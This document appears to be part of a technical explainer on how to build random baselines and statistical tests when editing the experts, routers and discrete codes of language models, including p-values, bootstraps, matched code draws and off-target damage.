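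Yoon and colleagues acknowledge that their measure may overstate the room for improvement where the actual token was "a fortunate sample". A researcher could find out how much of the gap is real by sampling several correct continuations from the same point, choosing the best route using some of them, and scoring it on the others.

### Does retraining the router help on new problems?

Their second experiment avoids this problem, because the retrained router has to choose routes before the next token is known. They used about 2,200 correct solutions per model. At each token where the model's loss was above 0.1, they sampled alternative routes and trained the last layer's router to prefer the best one if it beat the current route. They then tested Qwen3-30B-A3B and GPT-OSS-20B on 90 problems from two other competitions, AIME and HMMT, with 160 attempts per problem.

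The retrained routers did slightly better than the original model at most values of K on pass@K, the probability that at least one of K attempts is correct. The two sets of 95% intervals did not overlap at some values of K. Yoon and colleagues describe the improvement as small and present it only as evidence that better routing is possible, which is a fair reading of the curves.

However, it seems that little of the gap could be closed. On solutions written by the original Qwen3, picking the best route in hindsight would have raised the average probability of the actual next token by about four points. The retrained router left that average almost unchanged, at just under 90%. On fragile tokens, its default route ranked first more often (1.9% of the time, up from 0.6%), but the probability of the actual token fell from 37.5% to 35.0%. A default route that had become more variable would also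 rank first more often, without being better on average.

The comparison also lacks a random change to the router. This is a serious omission with pass@K, which can rise simply because attempts become more varied. In *Certain Head, Uncertain Tail*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) kept the router's top five experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B and drew the other three at random from those ranked 6th to 32nd, favouring experts with higher scores. They had not identified better routes for the test questions, yet pass@32 rose from 85.4% to 91.9% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Across four models and three benchmarks, pass@64 rose by an average of 4.3 points.

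Chen and colleagues draw new experts for every token of every attempt, which adds more variety than a fixed change to a router would. Their result shows why the control is necessary, but it doesn't show how much a random router update would achieve. One possible control is to train the router in the same way towards a randomly chosen alternative instead of the best one, and to stop when its weights have changed by the same amount.

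Selection can also affect which problems are tested. Chen and colleagues collected 13 problems that Qwen3 had failed in all 32 ordinary attempts. With random routing, the model solved four of them in 32 new attempts, compared with one when they raised the sampling temperature instead. It is fair to compare these two results with each other, but not to count the rise from zero to four as an improvement due to random routing, because the model might also have solved some of the problems in 32 more ordinary attempts.

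### Searching for a fix with the answer known

Some studies search separately for each question and use the known answer to guide the search. In *Skip a Layer or Loop it?*, Li, Li and Zhou (2025) skipped or repeated blocks of a model's layers in up to 200 trial runs per question, rewarding layer sequences that gave the correct answer. This raised a small Llama model's accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of mostly four-option science questions, from 27.8% to 95.8%. For over 60% of the errors across their tests, the search found a sequence that gave the correct answer.

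On a four-option test, 27.8% accuracy is close to the 25% expected from guessing, and eleven independent guesses would include the right answer 95.8% of the time. All six models that Li and colleagues tested reached exactly 95.8% on this benchmark, although their ordinary accuracy ranged from 24.8% to 76.0%. This shared ceiling probably comes from the questions or the scoring, and is little evidence of how well each model can reason. Guessing among four options cannot explain the gains on open-ended mathematics, where the same Llama model rose from 7.0% to 63.6% on the easiest level. But the model had 200 attempts, each checked against the answer, which gave it far more chances to succeed than a single ordinary run.

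*Skip a Layer or Loop It?* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026), published a year later by the same authors under nearly the same title, takes a better approach. Li, Li and Zhou used the search to show that suitable layer orders exist and to collect examples of them, then trained a small network on these examples to predict an order from the question alone. For Llama-3.2-3B, averaged over five levels of difficulty, the search raised accuracy from 27.8% to 67.8%. On test questions, the network, which did not have the answer, raised accuracy from 33.0% to 35.2%. The two sets of questions are not identical, but most of the search's 40-point gain clearly depended on knowing the answer.

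Even that small gain may not replicate. Westerhoff, Olbrich and colleagues (2026), in *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas*, repeated the work with three random seeds for the search. With the original prompt, the predictor's effect on this model's accuracy ranged from −4.7 to +0.1 points, depending on the seed and the difficulty.

The predictor did help Qwen2.5-3B, but the reason was the answer format. The model had to put its answer in a box within 50 tokens, and it usually started reasoning and ran out of tokens. At the second difficulty level, the unmodified model scored 0.7%. The predictor added between 0.7 and 13.5 points, while a single layer order, chosen on validation questions and used for every test question, added 23 to 30. When Westerhoff and colleagues put one worked example in the prompt, the unmodified model scored 36.9%, and neither method improved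 on that.

They also tested the searched layer orders on MMLU-Pro, a test with up to ten answer options. For 6,866 questions that Qwen3-8B had answered wrongly, the search had found an order that gave the right letter. They shuffled the options without changing their content and ran the same orders again. Accuracy fell from 94.2% to 17.7%. Under the same shuffling, the unmodified model's accuracy on the whole test fell only from 42.2% to 41.9%. Most of the "corrections" therefore depended on the position of the right option. A study that searches for experts instead of layer orders could run this check with almost no extra computation.

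### Equal tries, then new questions

A fair random baseline goes through the same search as the target. If the researcher tried 50 candidate sets of experts and kept the best, the baseline should be the best of 50 random sets, drawn from a matched pool and selected by the same rule on the same questions. The researcher should then compare the two selected sets on questions not used for selection.

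Testing the target on new questions removes the luck that helped it win the search, which is why Lu and colleagues chose their expert on one half of their facts and measured its effect on the other. If the target then beats single random sets, it is better than a typical set. But a random search with 50 tries might have found a set that works just as well, in which case the selection method is no better than random search. Only a comparison with a random search given the same number of tries can test for that.

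Westerhoff and colleagues made this kind of comparison with ordinary sampling. They ranked layer orders by how many training and validation questions each one solved, then ran the top 100 on 500 new questions per difficulty level. For 71% of the questions on average, at least one of the 100 orders found the right answer, while a single ordinary run did so for 28%. With five tries each, the top orders solved 43% and ordinary sampling solved 37%. The layer orders carry over to new questions, but their advantage falls from 43 points to 6 when both methods get the same number of tries. In either case, someone has to recognise the right answer among the candidates.

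Giving the baseline equal tries is not enough if its tries are much worse on average. On MMLU-Pro, at least one of the predictor's five suggested layer orders gave the right answer for 62.5% of questions, compared with 45.3% for five random orders. But the predictor's suggestions always included the unmodified model, which scores 43.9% alone, while a single random order averaged 17.0%. Westerhoff and colleagues therefore tried the unmodified model's answer plus the fixed letters A to D, which included the right answer for 62.8% of questions without any edit to the layers. If the target's options include the unmodified model, the random baseline's options should include it too.

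Researchers can also avoid using the answer. *Rewiring Experts on the Fly* (Su, Yang and colleagues, 2025) adjusts the router's scores so that the model better predicts the text it has already read or written, then lets it continue. In DeepSeek-V2-Lite, concentrating the adjustment on the layers with the most decisive routing raised the average over five benchmarks from 50.9% to 53.6%, while using randomly selected layers lowered it to 49.8%. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming tasks, the chosen layers solved nine more tasks than the random ones. The paper gives a single figure for random selection in this comparison, without a range over several draws, so it is hard to tell how unusual a nine-task lead would be.

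### A p-value from random draws

With several random draws, a researcher can calculate how unusual the target is. Let N be the number of draws and b the number whose effect equals or exceeds the target's. Then

$$p = \frac{b+1}{N+1}$$

If the target is no different from the N random alternatives, it is equally likely to take any of the N + 1 places in the ranking, so the probability that at most b alternatives match or beat it is (b + 1)/(N + 1). This holds however the effects are distributed.

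*Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero* (Phipson and Smyth, 2010) explains why the simpler b/N is wrong. If the target beats all 19 random draws, b/N gives zero, although this happens by chance one time in 20. The added one counts the target itself among the possible outcomes. *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) gives the conditions under which the formula is exact, including that all draws differ from each other and from the original. Repeated draws make the p-value slightly too large, which is safer than making it too small.

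The number of draws also limits how small the p-value can be. With three draws, it cannot fall below 0.25, however far ahead the target is. Reaching 0.05 takes 19 draws, and reaching 0.01 takes 99. Te Lintelo and colleagues compared each of their masks with three permutations of each kind, so the 0.25 limit applies to each mask. The differences they found are still convincing because they are large, but a mask's rank among four adds little evidence.

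Sometimes there are too few alternatives to compare the target against. A Qwen3 layer has only seven other experts active on a given token, so the p-value from one token cannot go below 1/8, or 0.125. In Mixtral, which has one other active expert, the limit is 0.5. Studies of this kind therefore have to combine evidence across many prompts.

The formula assumes the target had no advantage over the draws. If the researcher selected and scored the target on the same questions, comparing it with single random edits gives a p-value that is too small. In that case, each draw should be a complete random search that keeps its best result.

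### Testing across questions

The p-value above is based on random choices of experts, with the questions held fixed. A target could beat 99 random sets on one list of 50 questions and lose on another. To test for this, the researcher needs to measure how much the results vary between questions.

Every edit should run on the same questions, so that hard and easy ones affect all of them equally. For question i, let $T_i$ be 1 if the target edit gives the right answer and 0 if not, and let $R_{ij}$ be the same for random edit j. The paired difference is

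$$d_i = T_i - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} R_{ij}$$

and its mean over the questions is the specificity.

A bootstrap gives a confidence interval for this mean. The researcher samples the questions with replacement to make a new list of the same length, recalculates the mean, and repeats this several thousand times. The interval spans the middle 95% of these means.

A sign-flip test gives a p-value. If the target and one random edit are interchangeable, the difference between them on each question is as likely to be positive as to be negative by the same amount. The researcher flips the signs of the differences at random many times and counts how often the mean is at least as large as the real one, again adding one to both the count and the total. This works best with a single random edit per question. When $d_i$ contains an average over many edits, a success might count as +0.9 and a failure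 as −0.1, so flipping the signs is not strictly justified and the bootstrap is the better choice.

Both methods require independent units, and questions often are not independent. The same fact in twelve languages, three rewordings of one problem or a thousand tokens from one solution tend to succeed or fail together. If each group has m members with a correlation of ρ between them, the variance of the mean grows by a factor of

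$$1 + (m-1)\rho$$

For 100 questions in 12 languages with ρ = 0.5, the factor is 6.5, so the 1,200 answers carry about as much information as 185 independent ones. Resampling whole groups, or flipping their signs together, accounts for this. It also shows when there are too few groups. With four groups, there are only 16 patterns of signs, so a one-sided test cannot give a p-value below 1/16, or 0.0625.

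The intervals that Yoon and colleagues report leave out this variation because they simulated new numbers of correct attempts for each problem but always kept the same 60 AIME and 30 HMMT problems. The intervals therefore show how the curves might change with more attempts at these problems, but not with different problems. Resampling the problems would probably widen the intervals considerably for each model separately, though pairing the two routers by problem would recover some of the precision.

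### Many layers and experts

A researcher who runs a separate test in each of 48 layers should expect two or three p-values below 0.05 even if no layer matters. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, M. Holm's method is slightly less strict. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/M, the next with 0.05/(M − 1) and so on, stopping at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold.

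These corrections need many random draws. For a p-value to reach 0.05/M, N must be at least 20M − 1, which is 959 draws per layer for 48 layers and 122,879 per expert for the 6,144 experts of Qwen3-30B-A3B. Using b/N with fewer draws can produce false positives that no correction removes, because a p-value of zero passes any threshold. In Phipson and Smyth's example from genetics, with 30,000 genes and 1,000 permutations for each, about 30 genes would get a p-value of zero by chance.

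Repeating the whole analysis with random targets usually takes less computation. In each repetition, the researcher replaces the target in every layer with a matched random set and records only the largest effect across all layers. The largest effect in the real analysis must then exceed all of these maxima. Nineteen repetitions are enough to reach 0.05, however many layers there are, because each repetition has as many chances to produce a large effect as the real analysis did. Random edits in the last layer often have much larger effects than those elsewhere, so the researcher should first divide the effects in each layer by the spread of random effects there. Otherwise, the last layer would supply nearly all the maxima and hide a real effect in an earlier layer.

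### An invented example

The numbers in this example are made up. A researcher wants to correct a model's errors in unit conversion by shutting out experts. She collects 240 questions that the model gets wrong, made up of 80 problems in three wordings each. She uses 40 of the problems (120 questions) for discovery and the other 40 for validation, so no problem appears in both sets.

On the discovery questions, she ranks the experts by risk difference, builds 50 candidate sets of ten and keeps the one that corrects the most errors, 27 of 120 (22.5%). On the validation questions, the same set corrects 18 (15.0%). The 7.5-point drop suggests how much luck contributed to the first figure.

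She then runs 99 random searches. In each one, she draws 50 sets matched to her candidates in layer and usage, keeps the set that scores best on the discovery questions, and scores it on the validation questions.

| | Discovery | Validation |
|---|---|---|
| Target set | 27 of 120 (22.5%) | 18 of 120 (15.0%) |
| Winners of the random searches, mean | 17 of 120 (14.2%) | 9 of 120 (7.5%) |

The specificity is 15.0 − 7.5 = 7.5 points, a third of the improvement that she would have reported from the discovery questions alone. Two of the 99 random winners correct 18 or more validation questions, so

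$$p = \frac{2+1}{99+1} = 0.03$$

Next, she checks whether the advantage is likely to extend to other problems. The paired differences have a standard deviation of 36 points across the 120 questions. If she treats the questions as independent, the standard error is 36/√120 = 3.3 points and the 95% interval runs from 1.1 to 13.9. But the three wordings of a problem usually succeed or fail together. When she averages the three differences for each problem first, the 40 averages have a standard deviation of 29 points, for a standard error of 29/√40 = 4.6 and an interval from −1.5 to 16.5. A bootstrap over problems would give a similar result.

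Her set therefore does better than most random searches on these questions, but 40 problems are too few to show that it would do so on others. For an 80% chance of detecting a 7.5-point advantage, she would need about (2.8 × 29/7.5)² ≈ 117 validation problems. If she had also run separate searches for three other kinds of error, the Bonferroni threshold would be 0.05/4 = 0.0125, and her p-value of 0.03 would be too high.

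## How are swapped codes compared with random codes?

Most of the controls described so far compare experts, and codes need the same comparisons. However, while shutting out an idle expert usually changes nothing, forcing a random code into a hidden state almost always changes that state, sometimes to a value the later layers never received in training.

### Swapping one state's code for another's

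Tamkin and colleagues introduced this kind of edit and first tried it on an artificial task. The task uses a finite-state machine with 100 states, numbered 00 to 99. From each state, the machine moves to one of ten randomly chosen successors, all equally likely. A four-layer transformer reads the state numbers digit by digit and predicts the next digit. Each of its attention heads and feed-forward blocks has a codebook of 10,000 codes and selects one code at a time.

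In the last three feed-forward layers, the researchers found state codes, which respond to the second digit of one particular state, and state-plus-digit codes, which respond to a digit only when it follows a particular state. State codes identified their states with an average precision of 97.1%, compared with 70.5% for the best single neurons. To test whether the codes also drive the predictions, the researchers replaced one state's code with another's and measured the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the resulting prediction and the normal prediction for the new state. This divergence is zero when the two predictions are identical. They scaled it so that the unedited model scores 1, and averaged it over 500 random changes of state.

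Swapping the state codes in the feed-forward layers moved the prediction most of the way to the prediction for the new state. With state-plus-digit codes, the two predictions became almost identical. Swapping codes in only one feed-forward layer, or in all the attention layers, had a much smaller effect.

These comparisons vary the layer, and Tamkin and colleagues report no swap to a random or unrelated code. A low score requires the prediction to move towards one particular state, which makes a random code less likely to produce one, but a random code could still lower the score. Suppose it made the model give all ten digits equal probability. If the model otherwise predicts the machine's true probabilities, this equal prediction would on average be closer to the prediction for the new state than the original prediction was. The scaled divergence would fall from 1 to about 0.6 for state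 codes, and to about 0.8 for state-plus-digit codes, after which only one or two digits are usually possible. The full swaps lowered it much further, so they are strong evidence even without a random code for comparison. The smaller drops from partial swaps are harder to interpret.

A suitable random alternative would be to draw a third state and use its codes in all three layers. Drawing each layer's code independently would represent three different states at once. With the third state's codes, the prediction should move towards that state's successors. *Beyond the Readout* (2026) used a similar control on continuous hidden states that represent numbers. The matched edit produced the intended number with an average accuracy of 0.799, compared with 0.089 for changes taken from unrelated numbers. In 49.1% of cases, the unrelated change put its own units digit into the answer, so the control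 did affect the output.

### Topic codes during generation

Tamkin and colleagues also steered a 410-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia articles. They looked for codes that were active on more than half of the tokens in some text, kept those that seemed to follow a topic, and activated them at every token of the prompt and the generated text. This model selects eight codes per attention head. They either replaced the least similar of the eight with the topic code or replaced all eight with copies of it. The table gives the percentage of generated texts that mentioned the topic:

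| Topic | Unedited | One code replaced | All eight replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video games | 2.5 | 55.0 | 75.0 |
| Football | 7.5 | 47.5 | 95.0 |
| Films | 27.5 | 42.5 | 90.0 |
| Songs | 20.0 | 32.5 | 85.0 |

Every figure is a multiple of 2.5, which suggests 40 texts per condition. If so, the increase for songs with one code replaced is from 8 texts to 13, which could easily be chance, unlike the larger increases.

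This experiment also lacks random codes, but the codes for other topics could serve as unrelated codes. The researchers detected topics with word lists, so they could have scored each topic's texts with the other topics' lists, such as the football texts with the film list, without generating new ones. The video-game list contained only the word "game", which texts about football often contain too. If the football codes raised the video-game score nearly as much as the video-game codes did, the 55% would be much weaker evidence of a video-game code.

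### Random codes in later work

Garg, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery for Interpreting Language Models*, did compare codes with other codes. They trained a codebook of 400 codes on the hidden states of existing models. For each sentence, they found the word that contributed most to the model's answer, looked up its code and removed that code's direction from the vector representing the sentence. A small separate classifier then tried to label the sentence. As controls, they removed either a random direction or the direction of another code in use, averaging over five such codes. The table shows the classifier's accuracy in percent for four of their nine comparisons:

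| Model and task | Unedited | Word's own code removed | Other code removed | Random direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, film reviews | 87.8 | 5.9 | 62.0 | 81.9 |
| RoBERTa, news topics | 72.8 | 9.9 | 28.6 | 68.8 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, film reviews | 87.3 | 61.1 | 70.6 | 87.5 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, news topics | 88.8 | 75.4 | 71.4 | 88.8 |

The word's own code did more damage than other codes in eight of the nine comparisons, but the difference depends heavily on the control. For RoBERTa on news topics, the word's own code did 59 points more damage than a random direction but only 19 points more than another code. For Qwen on the same task, it did 13 points more damage than a random direction but 4 points less than another code.

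The other codes were probably still too easy to beat, because Garg and colleagues favoured those farthest from the word's own code. Distant codes are likely to have less in common with the sentence, so removing them takes less away. Accuracy on film reviews, which have only two labels, also fell oddly low, to 5.9%. Merely deleting the relevant information should leave a classifier guessing, at around 50%, so the edit must have moved most sentences to the wrong side of the classifier's boundary. The experiment scores a separate classifier, so it doesn't show what the edit would do to the language model's own output.

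A newer method, *TRACE* (Garg, Yu and colleagues, 2026), learns 800 codes and labels each as harmful or benign according to the responses in which it appears. When a hidden state maps to a harmful code, the method turns the state in the direction from that code's average state to that of the nearest benign code. On one set of prompts, this lowered Qwen3-8B's share of harmful responses from 87.3% to 30.6%.

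The paper's further tests vary the strength, formula and weighting of the edit, but none uses a random target code. At the strength chosen for this test, the largest edits turn the hidden state three quarters of the way towards the new direction, or about 68 degrees if the two start at right angles. A turn that large towards almost any code might stop the model from producing usable harmful instructions. The edited text was also repetitive, averaging 0.51 on validation prompts on a score that equals 1 when no three-word sequence recurs. The paper accepts that degraded text may explain part of the drop in harmful responses. Turning the same states by the same angle towards a random code would show how much the benign target contributes.

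### Drawing a matched code

A swap changes the hidden state by the difference between the new code and the old one, so its size is the distance between them:

$$d = \|c_{\text{new}} - c_{\text{old}}\|$$

Equal-norm scaling works for an expert's contribution but not for a code swap, because a point halfway between two codes is not a code, and later layers have only received codes from this position. The researcher therefore has to find an alternative code that is already about as far from the old code as the target is.

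Random codes also need to match the new code in frequency, but for a different reason than with experts. If the edit replaces a particular old code wherever it occurs, it changes the same positions whichever new code is used. However, training adjusts common codes more often and gives later layers more examples of them. A rare code may disturb the model simply because later layers seldom received it during training.

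One way to combine the two criteria is to measure mismatch on a logarithmic scale, so that half and double count equally. With f for frequency, r for a candidate and T for the target:

$$D_r = \sqrt{\left(\ln\frac{f_r}{f_T}\right)^2 + \left(\ln\frac{d_r}{d_T}\right)^2}$$

In this invented example, the old code is the vector (3, 4). The last column shows how much the score changes for the word that the target should promote.

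| New code | Vector | Frequency | Distance from old code | Mismatch | Change in score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | (6, 0) | 1.0% | 5.0 | – | +3.0 |
| P | (3, 5) | 1.0% | 1.0 | 1.61 | +0.2 |
| Q | (−2, 4) | 0.1% | 5.0 | 2.30 | −1.0 |
| R | (−1, 2) | 0.8% | 4.5 | 0.25 | +1.1 |

Code P is the closest match to the target in frequency, but it barely moves the hidden state. Code Q is the closest match in how far it moves the hidden state, but the model uses it only a tenth as often as the target. Code R is second best on both properties and by far the best match overall. The target's advantage is 2.8 over P, 4.0 over Q and 1.9 over R, so matching on only one property would have overstated the advantage.

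One matched code is not enough, for the reasons given earlier for experts. The researcher can set a limit on the mismatch in advance, such as 0.3, and draw repeatedly from all the codes within that limit. If the target replaces different codes at different positions, the researcher has to recalculate the distances for each replaced code.

### Unused codes and near-duplicates

Many codebooks contain codes that the model never selects. In the finite-state model, the last feed-forward codebook used only 247 of its 10,000 codes on about 1.3 million test tokens, and the first used only 11. A uniform draw from the last codebook would pick an unused code 97.5% of the time. Training updates only the codes that the network selects, so an unused code may be little more than an arbitrary vector. The pool should therefore contain only codes in use, and the study should report their number. Training can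 keep most codes in use. The *TRACE* training procedure resets codes that fall out of use, and 796 of the 800 codes in one of its codebooks appeared in at least 25 training responses.

*CALR* (2026) tested a model that reasons in continuous internal vectors instead of written words. Accuracy was 0.43 with the original vectors, 0.42 with vectors from a different problem, and 0.01 with random vectors. The model needed vectors of a familiar kind, but not the ones belonging to the problem. Testing only random vectors, which are unfamiliar to the model, could misleadingly suggest that the content of the original vectors matters.

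Near-duplicates cause the opposite problem. Swapping one for another hardly changes anything, so if the random pool is full of them, almost any target will stand out. *The Interpretability of Codebooks in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning is Limited* (Eaton, Balloch and colleagues, 2024) reports that codes in models trained on the game Crafter were inconsistent and not guaranteed to be unique. Distance matching removes alternatives too close to the old code, but two distant codes can still lead to the same prediction.

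States can also share a code. The finite-state task has 100 states and 686 combinations of a state and a following digit, but the last layer uses only 247 codes. Tamkin and colleagues found that states sharing a code tend to have similar next-digit predictions. A random swap between two such states would leave that layer unchanged. The researcher should exclude these swaps before running the comparison, because excluding alternatives after seeing their effects would invalidate a rank-based p-value.

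A swap can also be harmless because the model ignores its codes altogether. *CALR* tested a reasoning model with discrete codes, and the model's accuracy was about 0.53. Accuracy stayed the same when the codes were constant or came from another problem, and was 0.52 with random codes and 0.51 with none. Deleting all the codes is a useful first test, since we learn little from comparing individual codes if the model can do without them.

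### Several codes at once

*CodeUnlearn* (2024) found that selecting only one code from a single codebook reduced performance too much, so it selected several. With eight active codes, a researcher has to decide which one to replace, and the random edit must replace the same one so that any difference between the two edits comes from the codes they add. The random code should not already be among the eight, or the edit would only add a second copy of it.

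Replacing all eight codes with copies of one code also changes the length of their sum. Eight orthogonal codes of equal length add up to a vector about 2.8 times as long as one code, while eight copies add up to a vector eight times as long. The real difference is probably smaller, because codes selected for the same hidden state usually overlap. Still, some of the extra effect in the last column of the topic table may come from length. Using eight copies of a random code would control for this.

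### Codes that never occur in the context

A code can be common overall but never occur at the position under test. In the finite-state model, state codes respond to second digits and state-plus-digit codes respond to first digits. Putting a state-plus-digit code where a state code belongs would create a combination that the later layers have not received before, even if both codes are equally common. Code frequency should therefore be measured at comparable positions, which here are the second digits of states.

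Topic steering is different because the target code may never occur in the original context. For example, a prompt about a war would not normally activate a football code. If the random codes had to occur in that context, they would fit the prompt better than the target does, and the comparison would be unfair. A better match is a set of codes for other topics that are also absent from such prompts but are as common as the target elsewhere.

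### Two baselines from sparse features

A similar problem arises with sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that rewrite a hidden state as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Unlike a code, a feature can be active to any degree, so researchers can adjust the strength of an edit. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025) strengthened individual features of Gemma 2 9B and had a language model describe the effect in a few words. They then measured how much more probable that description was given the edited text than given unedited text. They adjusted the strength for each feature so that every edit changed the next-word distribution by about the same KL divergence, because a strong enough edit can make any feature look easy to describe.

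One baseline repeated the whole procedure with a random dictionary of 131,072 directions, to control for the possibility that pushing the model in any direction produces an effect a language model can describe. The other kept the real features and edits but shuffled the descriptions among them, to control for descriptions vague enough to fit almost any text. Real features with their own descriptions scored higher than both baselines, especially with stronger edits.

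The same baselines help to judge descriptions of when a feature is active. In one test, a language model used the description to decide whether the feature was active on the marked words in a text. Guessing would score 0.5. The median score was 0.51 for random descriptions, 0.55 for the random dictionary and 0.76 for the real features, so the procedure can apparently find a slight pattern even in random directions.

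For codes, the shuffled baseline would pair each swap with the description of another code, much as question shuffling did for experts. A random dictionary suits codes less well, because a model trained with a codebook has adapted to its codes and would probably break down with random ones. Paulo and colleagues matched the strength of their edits, usually to within 10% of the intended KL divergence, but did not match features by how often they are active, so neither baseline replaces a matched draw from the codes in use.

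## Where can an edit do damage outside its target?

An edit can beat every matched control at correcting errors and still turn correct answers into wrong ones. An off-target effect is any change in behaviour that the researcher did not intend. Such effects can occur in near variants of the corrected item, in other tasks, and in ordinary text.

Suppose a model gives Sydney as the capital of Australia, and a researcher shuts out a few experts so that it answers Canberra. These invented items would test the edit at each distance:

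| Distance | Test item | Desired result |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected item | The capital of Australia is | Canberra instead of Sydney |
| Near variant | The largest city in Australia is | Still Sydney |
| Near variant | The capital of New Zealand is | Still Wellington |
| Other task | A baker makes 6 trays of 12 rolls and sells 50 rolls. How many are left? | Still 22 |
| Ordinary text | A paragraph from an encyclopedia article about volcanoes | The same next-word probabilities as before |

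Rewordings such as "Australia's seat of government is" test the on-target effect, since their answers should change too. For this edit, the question about the largest city is the most informative. If the experts simply promote the word "Sydney", shutting them out corrects the model's answer about the capital but also makes its answer about the largest city wrong.

The question-shuffling baseline described earlier also measures how much shutting out one question's experts damages the answers to another question, which is an off-target effect.

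### How the damage spreads

An expert with a narrow function can process a broad range of text. *The Expert Strikes Back* describes an OLMoE expert that closes brackets in LaTeX. The paper compared the mix of tokens this expert receives with the average mix in its layer, on a scale where 0 means an identical mix and values near 1 mean extreme specialisation. The expert scored at most 0.065, even when tokens were sorted into 5,000 fine groups. The words it promotes were much more distinctive, at 0.349. Disabling the expert to correct a bracket error would therefore also change how the model processes many other tokens.

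Removing an expert also brings in a replacement, as in the toy layer. The replacement and the remaining experts together gain exactly the removed expert's gate weight. *SPARE* (2026) uses this kind of reasoning to bound how much a removal can change a layer's output. If the removed experts had a total gate weight of G and no expert's output is longer than M, the layer's output changes by at most 2GM. This bound is only useful if M is small, and it is loose. For expert B in the toy layer, it is 11.25, while the actual change was 0.

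The altered hidden state then reaches later routers. With the notation used earlier, a change δh in the hidden state changes the router's scores by δz = W δh. Gu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MoEEdit*, approximate the resulting change in the softmax values, which for a single expert comes to

$$\delta p_i \approx p_i\Bigl(\delta z_i - \sum_j p_j\,\delta z_j\Bigr)$$

An expert gains probability if its score rises by more than the weighted average change across experts. When two experts are almost tied for the last place in the top k, even a tiny change in score can change which one is selected.

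Near-ties between experts are common. *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compares two programs running the same Qwen3-30B-A3B weights, one for generating text and one for training. The programs differ only in small numerical details, but about 10% of their routing decisions differed, and 94% of tokens went to a different expert in at least one layer. The KL divergence between the two programs' predictions was about 0.0015 nats, and it halved when the training program reused the generation program's expert choices.

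A researcher who measures rerouting should also rerun the unedited model to see how much the routes vary without any edit. Another useful test is to run the edited model with the unedited model's routing choices in all later layers. Any damage that disappears came from rerouting.

*TENP* (2026) found signs of this spread after removing experts from a DeepSeek model. The model selected some of the remaining experts more often and others less often, with larger shifts in deeper layers. The decreases must come from changed hidden states, because removing one expert cannot make the router drop another if the layer's input stays the same.

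An edit left on while a model generates text acts on every new token. Even an expert that runs on only 1% of tokens has a 99% chance of running at least once in a 500-token answer, if its uses are independent. The model also reads each word it has written, so one word changed by the edit can alter the rest of the answer even if the edit never acts again. *MASCing* applied its masks only while the model read the prompt, which limits how many tokens the masks act on directly but not the later effects of a changed word.

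### Exposure as a first estimate of risk

Before making an edit, a researcher can run the unedited model on held-out items at each distance and count how often the target experts run. If those experts run on 30% of tokens in the near variants but 1% of tokens in encyclopedia articles, the near variants are the first place to look for damage, because the average effect is exposure times effect per use. This estimate helps mainly when the edit shuts experts out, because forcing an expert in changes nearly every token at every distance.

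The control-prompt test in *The Expert Strikes Back* shows how often experts run on text meant for other experts. It covered ten random experts from each of three OLMoE layers, with 20 prompts per expert. Each prompt had a trigger word, where the expert should run, and a target word, which it should promote. In a sentence about "the elephant in the room", for example, the trigger is "the" and the target is "room".

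The researchers ranked the experts in the layer by how much each one directly raised the target word's score. On its own prompts, the tested expert was usually among the top eight. On control prompts, which were written for other experts in the same layer, the router did not select it in 80% of cases.

The tested experts were no more idle on the control prompts than an expert of average usage, which is idle on 87.5% of tokens because OLMoE runs 8 of its 64 experts on each token. The 80% figure also seems to refer to the trigger word alone. Over a 12-token prompt, an expert of average usage has about an 80% chance of running at least once, assuming tokens are routed independently. Finally, the test measured contributions without editing anything, and it counted only the direct path from the expert to the output, so it could not detect effects that pass through later layers.

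Blocking experts does limited damage when the router rarely selects them. On a token where none of the blocked experts would have run, the layer's computation is unchanged, provided the router rescales its gate weights over the selected experts. *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* found almost no effect when it blocked rarely selected experts. But if a blocked expert would have run on a token, attention can carry the resulting change to all the tokens after it.

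Su, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models*, found an extreme case. They skipped three of the 6,144 experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B whenever the router selected them, and compared this with skipping three random experts, drawn from the whole network or from the same layers. The random results for perplexity and GSM8K (school mathematics problems) are averages over five runs:

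| Experts skipped | Perplexity on WikiText-2 | GSM8K accuracy | MATH-500 accuracy, reasoning mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.70 | 89.6% | 88.0% |
| Three super experts | 59.86 | 42.4% | 1.4% |
| Three random experts | 8.71 | 89.8% | 89.0% |
| Three random experts, same layers | 8.70 | 89.6% | 88.0% |

The router gives these three experts exceptionally high scores on the first token of a text. Their outputs for that token contain enormous values, which make it an attention sink, a position that receives much of the attention from later tokens. When Su and colleagues skipped the three experts, attention to that position fell by around 90%. An expert that ran only on the first token of a 2,000-token text would have an exposure of 0.05%, but removing it could still affect the other 1,999 tokens. M, the longest expert output, is also far too large here for the limit of 2GM to be reassuring.

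Su and colleagues found the same super experts whatever text they used to look for them. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, layers 1, 2 and 3 each contain one, numbered 68, 92 and 82 respectively. Aleksandrov and colleagues used the same criterion and found the same three, as well as two in GPT-OSS-20B. Checking an edit's target against such a list takes almost no work.

Removing many rarely used experts can also add up to serious damage. *FN-Prune* (2026) notes that usage predicts removal damage fairly well when the share of experts removed is moderate, but choosing by usage alone can still hurt accuracy. In *How to Score Experts for One-Shot MoE Expert Pruning* (2026), removing the least-used quarter of OLMoE's experts lowered accuracy on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, from 49.0% to 38.2%. Removing the quarter with the smallest weighted outputs lowered it only to 48.7%. The advantage of choosing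 by weighted output depends on the task, since on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, accuracy fell from 76.6% to 69.1% with the first method and 69.5% with the second.

### Measuring the change

Let $p_t$ be the unedited model's next-token distribution at position t and $q_t$ the edited model's, with both models reading the same text of T tokens. Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, compares these measures:

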